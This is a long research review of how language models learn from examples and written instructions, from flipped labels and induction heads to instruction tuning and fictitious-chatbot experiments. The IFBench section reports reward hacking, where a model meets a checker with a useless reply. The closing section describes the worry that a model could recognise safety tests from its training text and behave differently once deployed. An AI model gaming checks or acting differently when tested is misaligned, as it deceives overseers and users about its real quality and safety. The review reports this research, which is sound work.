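Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran the flipped-label test on five families of models, with 16 examples per label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 90.3% of answers right with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped, so it was mostly following the examples rather than the ordinary meaning of the words. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, also fell well below chance. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

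This also accounts for an apparently contradictory result from Min and colleagues, whose models kept most of the benefit of having examples even when every label was wrong. They tested models with 774 million and 6 billion weights, and models of that size also mostly ignored flipped labels in the later experiments. Even so, the 6-billion-weight model lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On one set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, the largest PaLM model scored well above chance, but the two smaller ones scored around chance.

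Finetuning models to follow written instructions improved their use of arbitrary labels but made them worse at following flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that finetuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although none of those examples had flipped labels. The models had apparently learned a general habit of taking a label's meaning from the prompt.

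### Why an arbitrary word can serve as a label

Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, suggest that pretraining on ordinary text prepares a model for "foo" and "bar" because the text contains words such as "she", whose meaning changes from one document to the next. To predict what follows "she", a model has to work out from earlier sentences whom the word refers to, much as it has to work out what "foo" stands for from the examples in the prompt.

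They show that an idealised model, which never writes anything inconsistent with its context, satisfies

average log-probability of the correct label over T examples ≥ (1/T) log P(z),

where P(z) is the probability, before any examples, that the labels have the meanings used in the prompt. The model pays a fixed total cost for an unusual meaning, spread over all the examples. If P(z) is 1 in 1,000, the correct label gets an average probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of at least 18% over 4 examples and 65% over 16. Using "positive" for bad films is much rarer in ordinary text than giving a new meaning to a word that has none, so flipped labels need more examples. Chiang and Yogatama also trained small transformers on an artificial language of logical deductions, in which a few words changed meaning between documents. The transformers became able to use those words as labels in new tasks.

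However, flipped and arbitrary labels for reviews still rely on the distinction between praise and complaint, which the model already has. The experiments show that large models can learn new names for familiar categories, but leave open whether a model can learn a new category.

### The label tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and the newer results come mostly from small models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper puts more weight on the finding that no prediction matched both the true label and the flipped one, but with only two labels, that would be impossible for any model. The rates near 50% do suggest that flipped examples weakened the models' prior associations without replacing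 them.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both influences in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the model favours the fitting label by a factor of about 7. Each prompt appeared once with ordinary labels and once with flipped ones. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

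ordinary margin = R + P, and flipped margin = R − P,

so adding and subtracting the two margins gives R and P separately. R came to between 2.7 and 2.9 and P to between 2.2 and 2.7. The examples therefore had a strong effect even though the models looked undecided on flipped labels, because the meaning of the words pulled almost equally hard the other way.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) confirmed that random labels do little harm in six models with up to 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B and two Qwen3.5 models. Giving all the examples the same label did far more harm. After eight examples labelled "cat", the models correctly labelled at most 12% of descriptions of dogs, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced set. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog", but none when all eight were "cat".

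In a further test, Liu drew the labels from five words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu describes this as retrieval from the labels in the prompt, and argues that it conflicts with the view that models infer a task. The result does not seem to conflict with that view, because eight labels without a "dog" are good evidence that "dog" is not a permitted answer, and someone who inferred the task from those examples would avoid it too. Liu's measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B are more informative. When the labels were identical, the correct answer, "dog", could be read from the model's middle layers almost every time, and the upper layers then replaced it with the label from the prompt.

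Similar tests exist for models that process images and video. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses pictures in which the right answer contradicts the one a model's training would suggest. In other prompts, it replaces the name of the thing to count with a placeholder such as "target shapes", so that only the examples specify what to count. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that extra examples reduced errors on tasks such as solving mazes for two video models, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, though Seedance was more prone to mix up the examples when there were many. Extra examples could also help a model that only needs to identify a familiar task, so the video result provides less evidence about learning than the placeholder design can.

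### Fitting functions that never occurred in training

Researchers need to know every task in a transformer's training data to test whether it can learn a relation that was not in that data. For *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a transformer from scratch on only numbers. Each prompt listed some inputs with the value of a linear function at each, followed by a new input for which the model had to predict the function's value.

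If each input has two numbers, the function is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the prompt gives f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = −1, and the model has to find f(2, 4). The examples imply that w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, so the answer is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. A fuzzy lookup would return −1 if it used the nearer example, or 1 if it averaged the two.

In the real experiment, each input had 20 numbers, and Garg and colleagues drew a new random set of weights w for every training prompt. They measured squared error on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. On new functions, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, becomes exact at 20 examples. Averaging the values at the nearest inputs did far worse than the model.

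Recalling the closest single function from training cannot explain the model's accuracy. The model was trained on about 32 million functions, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would give an error of around 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the model's. When they trained with only 10,000 different functions, the model reached a similar accuracy, while the best match would have given an error of about 0.5. These calculations do not rule out a blend of several stored functions, which could come closer than any one of them.

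### When a model stops choosing among stored tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested blending directly. They fixed the number of functions M that a transformer met in training and compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. One chooses among the stored functions. It gives each stored set of weights wᵢ a share pᵢ according to how well it fits the examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) in the prompt, and blends them:

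ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² measures the random noise in the values. The other method, ridge regression, ignores the stored functions and calculates the weights from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y collect the example inputs and values, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, σ² is 0.25, and training contained only the functions y = x and y = 3x. The prompt now comes from a new function, y = 2.5x, and its one example is x = 2, y = 5. On this example, y = 3x is off by 1 and y = x is off by 3, so the blend puts nearly all its weight on y = 3x and estimates a slope of 3.00. Ridge regression estimates 10/4.25, or 2.35. After ten such examples, ridge regression estimates 2.48, while the blend still estimates 3.00 because more examples only shift more of its weight to the closest stored function.

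Every training prompt came from one of the M stored functions, so blending those functions was the best possible strategy in training. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer did this and performed badly on new functions. With more, it began to beat the blend on new functions. Raventós and colleagues then trained the model on more prompts without adding functions. With up to about 16,000 functions, the extra training could push the model back towards the blend. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, extra training moved the model closer to ridge regression instead, and it handled new functions about as well as ridge regression does.

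This matters to the lookup question because the same type of network, with the same training objective, can learn either method. Above the threshold, the model does slightly worse on its training tasks than a lookup would, and much better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues also compared it with a looser lookup, which treats each stored function as the centre of a cloud of similar functions. Even when they chose the cloud width that best suited the new functions, the transformer did better at moderate numbers of functions. This fuzzy lookup, whose similarity measure is fully specified, therefore fails to explain the results.

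The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ as the inputs grew from 8 numbers to 32, although the number of stored functions needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². This fits Morris and colleagues' explanation that models learn general patterns when they run out of room to store cases separately, but that explanation cannot be complete, because widening the larger transformer did not change the threshold.

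The new functions in these experiments are still linear, and every training prompt was an exercise in fitting a linear function. In the library case, this is like changing the daily rate but keeping the same kind of rule. The threshold of about 2¹⁴ tasks also cannot be applied to language models, because no one knows how to count the tasks in a corpus of ordinary text.

Language models have done much worse at similar problems. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on linear functions such as y = 20x − 13. Given five examples of a function, the model found the value for another input only 30% of the time, although two examples are enough to determine a line. When the prompt stated the formula instead, it was right 96% of the time. Having a model first write down its own guess at the formula also helped considerably. So the model could apply a linear rule reliably,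 but often failed to infer one from examples in a single step.

### Induction heads: a lookup performed on the prompt

The parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens are called attention heads. At the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q. At each token up to and including that one, it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. Its output is

Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

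where d is the length of the lists. This is a fuzzy lookup, but its stored entries are tokens in the prompt, not training examples. Training determines what counts as a match and what the head copies.

An induction head uses this mechanism to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose each word is one token, and a prompt mentions "Marrow Street" once and later contains "Marrow" again.

1. In an early layer, one head records at each token which token came before it. The position of "Street" now carries the information "preceded by Marrow".
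2. At the second "Marrow", the induction head's query matches positions that carry this information.
3. The head attends to "Street" and copies it, which makes "Street" more probable as the next word.

An induction head can continue a repeated phrase even if the phrase never appeared in the training data. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identify these heads by giving a model the same 50 random tokens twice and measuring how much each head, at a repeated token, attends to the token that followed it the first time. An induction head is therefore a lookup table that the model fills in as it processes the prompt, and the model learns a general procedure for using that table during training.

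*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared at the same point in training as an improvement in using earlier text, and removing them undid part of the improvement. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a rather indirect measure of task learning. It also found that removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. It attributes this to worse ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that the earlier text can help predict.

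### Function vectors

A model cannot complete the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" by copying, because "late" does not appear in it. Researchers found a different mechanism for prompts like this. They run a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, average the outputs of certain attention heads across those prompts, and sum the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt with no useful examples can make the model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt tested this on prompts in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples, and the vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models.

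A function vector for opposites can't contain every pair of opposites in English. The pairs presumably come from the model's weights, and the vector selects the task that uses them. That looks more like recognising a task than learning one, although a vector could in principle also encode something new, such as a daily rate.

To compare the mechanisms, Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes information specific to the current prompt. Then they tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy, but some heads score fairly high on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also removed each type while sparing the strongest heads of the other type. In models with over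 a billion weights, removing induction heads this way did no more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

Earlier researchers had reached a different answer largely because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The tasks probably contributed too, since Yin and Steinhardt chose test questions whose answers were not in the prompt and so could not be copied from it.

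Induction heads may still matter during training. They appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also compares removing induction-like heads with removing random ones, in models with up to 1 billion weights. Its title is a warning against inferring a head's importance from its copying behaviour alone.

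### Looking up a category instead of a word

The account by Gao and Gao brings copying and abstraction together for one kind of task, labelling sentences with arbitrary words. Suppose complaints carry the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo". In Qwen3-4B, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the category of each example sentence into the internal state at its label. The position of "bar" now carries both the label and the information "follows a complaint".
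2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write a code for the category of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this code with the categories stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
4. Around two dozen other heads push against the most recent label, which the copying heads would otherwise favour.

The copying also depends on a label having appeared at least twice. Until then, most of the copying heads attend to the first token of the prompt and retrieve nothing useful. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per category and 96% of the time with six.

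Gao and Gao tested these steps by activation patching, copying an internal state from one run into another to see its effect. When they replaced one example's sentence with one from the other category but kept its label, most of the effect on the answer ran through the keys at the label positions. When they swapped the labels instead, it ran through the values. Replacing a complaint with a different complaint of the same length hardly changed the answer. The match therefore depends on a sentence's category rather than its wording.

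Gao and Gao call the mechanism a "gated associative lookup". It looks up examples in the prompt and matches them by a category that the model learned in training. From the examples, the model learns only which label goes with which category. It never learned some rules, such as ones based on the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. The internal state that the copying heads use had no simple representation of these rules. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing category into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the copying worked once the heads had a category to match.

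This limit is real, but its extent is uncertain. Gao and Gao studied two-category tasks with up to twelve examples, in models with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models represent more categories, and a model that writes out its reasoning can test a rule about letters step by step. The transformers that fitted linear functions also computed a new relation from their examples, but they had been trained only on that task.

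### A rule stated in the prompt

Examples are only one way to put a task into a prompt. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) place copying a word, working out what a pronoun refers to, learning from examples and following a written instruction on one spectrum, because in each case earlier text improves later predictions. They recommend testing separately what a model can learn from a prompt, how the prompt can present it, and how flexibly the model can apply it. In the library case, a tester could state the daily rate in the prompt instead of listing fines, then ask how late a book is if its fine is £3.00. A model that had only matched the question to similar examples would struggle with this.

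Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, examined how a written rule affects the internal state of Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the rule and recorded the resulting difference in the internal state. Adding this difference while the model processed the prompt with the altered rule made it follow the original rule in 98% of cases on average. The rate was 15% when they added a difference from another rule, and 8% when the difference did not come from a rule. A written rule therefore produces an internal state that can direct the answer even when the rule is absent from the prompt, much as a function vector does for a task given by examples.

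## Training models to follow written instructions

Instruction tuning is the finetuning that gives a model the habit of acting on a request instead of merely continuing the text. For each pair of an instruction and a good response, training raises

log p(response | instruction).

A lookup table of the training instructions and their responses could score perfectly on those same instructions. To find out whether a model has learned anything more general, researchers have to test it on instructions unlike any in its training data.

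### Holding out whole kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They then finetuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on all the clusters except the one they wanted to test, and called the result FLAN. When they tested whether the model could tell if one sentence implies another, they also left out paraphrase detection because the two tasks are similar.

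FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no examples in the prompt and the best template for each dataset. Scores on held-out task clusters generally rose as training covered more clusters. Instruction tuning helped less on tasks already phrased as a sentence to complete, where an instruction adds little.

To check whether practice at many tasks was enough to produce these gains, the researchers finetuned other copies of the model without instructions. They trained one copy on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation, and another on the same kind of data plus the name of the dataset. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to the first copy, because the test used instructions and its finetuning had included none.

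In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. But later researchers have successfully instruction-tuned models with 7 billion weights or fewer, so size alone can't explain the drop.

### The right task under the wrong instruction

A model can do well on a held-out task without using the instruction if the input makes the task obvious. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested for this by giving models bad instructions. Each question contained two pieces of text, and the model had to decide whether the first implied the second. Some instructions described this task ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Misleading ones asked something else, such as whether the text was sports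 news, and irrelevant ones inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes. The models learned from 4 to 256 answered examples, through finetuning or, for GPT-3, from the prompt.

Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones. Many misleading templates also worked about as well, although the harmful ones varied by model. The answer words mattered more. When a small model called ALBERT had to say "no" for "implied" and "yes" for "not implied", its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 percentage points lower.

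These results are weaker evidence against instruction following than they seem, because the answered examples contradicted the misleading instructions. A sensible learner who sees an instruction for one task and 32 answers that fit another should trust the answers.

The tests without examples avoid this problem. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, since all the sentences were grammatical. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind, and it was the only model that did.

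Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave similar prompts to people. When the instruction was irrelevant, people mostly ignored it and judged whether the second text followed from the first, as the models did, so ignoring an irrelevant instruction isn't evidence of failing to understand it. When the instruction was misleading, people did the task it named, but T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, often still judged whether the second text followed from the first. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though not consistently. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it always answered as if asked whether the first implied the second.

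### Learning the format of an answer

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions during training as well. They finetuned a model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and two worked examples. In one experiment, they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to a list of permitted answers and removed the definitions of all other tasks. Models trained and tested on these prompts did almost as well as models with full definitions. In another experiment, they kept the definition but gave a training example with a wrong answer in the right format. This hardly affected performance when there were at most 50 training items per task.

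Much of the gain seems to have come from learning the answer format. With a single training item per task, the share of classification answers on the permitted list rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as picking a permitted answer at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model also learned something beyond the format.

Kung and Peng are right that a higher score on held-out tasks doesn't by itself show that a model follows instructions, but each of their experiments left part of the instruction intact. A model without a definition still had two worked examples to infer the task from. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model that its developers had finetuned on more varied instructions. When they removed the definitions at test time, Alpaca's score on tasks with free-text answers fell from 44 to 35, so it was using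 the definitions.

### Training without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses, leaving each instruction blank. Another language model compared this model's answers with those of a copy finetuned on the same responses with their instructions included. The model finetuned only on responses won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B without any finetuning won 2.4%.

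This training did not connect any response with its instruction. Some responses began by restating the instruction, but removing these restatements made almost no difference.

The researchers also finetuned models on a single narrow task.

| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7B, comparisons won | OLMo-7B, comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
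| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model finetuned on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. If finetuning had created a fuzzy lookup over its examples, the model should have answered everything with a poem. Only the models finetuned on chess games behaved like such a lookup, answering almost every request with a chess game. The model finetuned on maths problems copied their style when a request resembled them. On most other requests, the only trace of the maths data was its ending of four hash signs and a number.

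A last experiment used no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the pretrained model's probabilities by those of a small hand-written program:

p(next token | text) ∝ p_pretrained(next token | text) × p_rules(next token | text).

The program's three rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise tokens already used, and shift the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely. This combination won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule cut that to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the connection between the request and the content of the answer must come from the pretrained weights.

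### How much was there after pretraining

Hewitt and colleagues tested for this connection directly. They took an instruction, its own response and a response to some other instruction, and checked whether

p(own response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction).

A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. Pretrained Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version, so it could already match responses to requests. But it may give an even higher probability to text that isn't a response. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", for example, it might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Finetuning on responses makes such continuations less likely.

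This also explains why stripped definitions hurt performance so little in Kung and Peng's experiments. If finetuning mainly teaches a model what a response looks like, the instructions in the finetuning data add little, even if the model can follow instructions well. Kung and Peng mention this possibility but did not study it.

Chiang and Yogatama suggest how pretraining could produce the connection, using an idealised model that never contradicts its context. In their account, an instruction u describes a task if an output y is acceptable for an input x exactly when u, x and y don't contradict one another. The model would then follow any instruction, including new ones. The theory seems incomplete, because consistency can rule out wrong answers without making the model answer at all. In ordinary text, a request for a recipe can be followed by another request that doesn't contradict it.

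So the ability to follow instructions seems to be largely latent after pretraining, but models may still have learned it from demonstrations, since the web is full of questions followed by answers. Llama 2's developers may also have put instruction data into its pretraining text. OLMo's developers did not do so intentionally, and its results were similar. Deliberately adding instruction data is therefore probably unnecessary, and ordinary exchanges between people could have been enough.

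### Instructions that contradict a habit

An instruction to do what a model would do anyway is a poor test of whether it follows instructions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore took 11 familiar tasks and changed a rule in each. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, a 2023 paper on models as graders, uses the sum 75 + 48, which works as follows in base 9:

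1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, or one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 134.

Someone who ignores the instruction gets 123. There are only 8,100 ordinary sums of two two-digit numbers, so a model could have memorised every one of them, but the memorised answer is wrong here. (The sum 21 + 34 would be useless as a test, because it comes to 55 in both bases.)

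GPT-4's accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments was as follows.

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked sums | Names the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

The last column shows the results of a check that the model understood the instruction. GPT-4 usually knew how to count in base 9, but it failed when it had to apply the rule inside a longer procedure. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that its skill depended on how often each base appeared in its training data.

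The same thing happened with a programming language identical to Python except that it numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, though it passed over 90% of simple checks on the new numbering.

Wu and colleagues concede that sums in an unfamiliar base may be inherently somewhat harder, and that people might also do worse under time pressure. They also found that the better GPT-4 did on the ordinary version of a task, the better it generally did on the altered version, so some of its skill carried over. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. The worked sums support this, because they more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy without adding any rule that the words "base 9" didn't already imply.

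Small models still had difficulty applying altered rules in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 7 billion and 3 billion weights after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model's successful outputs. When questions stated rules that were contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In their written reasoning, the models used familiar knowledge instead of the new rule.

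These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. A model that can disprove the unit distance conjecture can presumably add in base 9 if it writes out the steps. Newer test sets go beyond simple sums. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) combines arithmetic in the same unusual bases with other tasks, such as captioning altered images. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against the conventions they learned in training.

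### Unfamiliar constraints

Most current benchmarks of instruction following use constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. The best-known one, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 even some models with 2 billion weights scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types, so they wrote 58 new ones, such as writing two statements for every question, for a benchmark called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50% on it. The researchers take this as evidence of overfitting. They are probably right, but they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap.

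Training models on some constraints helped them follow others. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints that are not in IFBench and used reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding the model for meeting them. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights scored 45.9 on IFBench, up from 28.9. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some outside the five.

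But the learning was partly tied to the training cases. Models trained with maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with maximums of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models whose training range included the test range. A model that had fully learned "at most N sentences" should follow the instruction equally well for any N.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broader index of ability. Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, has since listed Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%. Scores differ by developer more than general ability would predict, so they probably depend heavily on what each company trains for. The 58 constraints have been public since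 2025, and outsiders can't tell which of the 2026 models were trained on them.

A model can also score highly with a useless answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well without added constraints. Three other models rated its answer 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this reply full marks for meeting the constraint, but its quality rating was 2. Among the leading models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

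Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term doesn't depend on the response, so a good response needs high values for the first two. The first measures whether the response meets the constraint, which is all that a checking program rewards, and the second measures whether it suits the request.

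In five small models, training on that reward raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45% on average, but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0. Yoon and colleagues then added a bonus for responses that, given the request alone, were about as likely as the model's own responses before this training. With the bonus, constraint satisfaction rose to only 35%, but quality was 4.6. On three benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria, models trained on the checker alone beat the original models in 14 of 45 comparisons, and models trained with the bonus did so in 40. So a model can get better at new checkable constraints while getting worse at following instructions in general.

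Finetuning on a thousand responses, or a few hundred poems, can make a pretrained model respond to a wide range of requests, so it cannot be taking its answers from those examples. But how well it carries out a request still depends on practice, as GPT-4's sums show. In all of these experiments the instruction was also in the prompt, so they cannot show whether a model would follow a rule it had seen only in training.

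## Acting on a description seen only in training: the fictitious chatbots

Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on statements about fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German", and then prompted the models to reply as Pangolin to an English question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, and the finetuning text contained no example of a chatbot speaking it. A model that replied "Es ist sonnig" would therefore be acting on a description it had seen only in training.

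The researchers were worried about safety tests. Pretraining text includes papers and code that describe how developers run these tests. A model that can act on such descriptions might pass a test the first time it encounters one, then behave differently once people are using it.

### Three ways to arrive at a German reply

| | Finetuning text | Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
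| Following the prompt | Nothing about the chatbot | An instruction to answer in German, and the question | Carry out the instruction |
| Reproducing an example | The same question with its German answer | The question | Return the stored answer |
| Using a description | "The Pangolin AI answers in German" and, separately, "Latent AI makes Pangolin" | The question, addressed to Latent's AI | Connect the two documents and produce German |

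The reply is identical in each case, so we can tell how the model produced it only from the training text and the prompt. Exact lookup can reproduce the example, but it has no German answer stored under Pangolin. Fuzzy lookup would probably return an English sentence about Pangolin.

### Repeated and reworded descriptions

The main experiments used seven chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". In the simpler version of the test, the prompt named the chatbot and included an input for it. Berglund and colleagues tried 100 inputs per chatbot and averaged the accuracy over all seven.

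They began by finetuning GPT-3-175B, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, on 300 copies of each description. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Training for five passes through the text instead of one did not improve the results.

The researchers then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none of the rewordings showed the task being done. Accuracy rose to 17%.

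They also tried adding demonstrations for three other chatbots that were not in the test, including one that answers in French. The idea was that a model might learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and apply this to the chatbots it had only read about. With the rewordings and 50 demonstrations per extra chatbot, GPT-3-175B reached 37%. With the demonstrations alone, it did no better than the untrained model.

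Berglund and colleagues do not settle why rewording matters so much. One plausible reason is that a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising a single string of words. When the wordings differ, they have little in common except their content, so learning the content is the easier way to predict them. The reworded data is also more realistic, because pretraining text usually states a fact in many ways. Mixing in ordinary web text, up to 80% of the finetuning data, lowered accuracy only modestly.

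### Which tasks the models could do

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the accuracies after finetuning on both the rewordings and the extra demonstrations:

| Chatbot and task | Smallest GPT-3 | GPT-3-175B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: fixed phrase | 60% | 100% | 76% |
| Raccoon: opposites | 0% | 70% | 51% |
| Aardvark: calling codes | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal: positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 15% |
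| Kakapo: names | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Pangolin: German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross: wrong answers | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's task is the closest to lookup, because its descriptions contain the required reply. A model that only repeated Quokka's phrase perfectly would average 14%, so the 17% that GPT-3-175B scored without demonstrations is weaker evidence than it appears. The results for Raccoon and Aardvark are stronger evidence, because their descriptions contain no pairs of opposites or calling codes, so the model had to combine the description with knowledge from pretraining.

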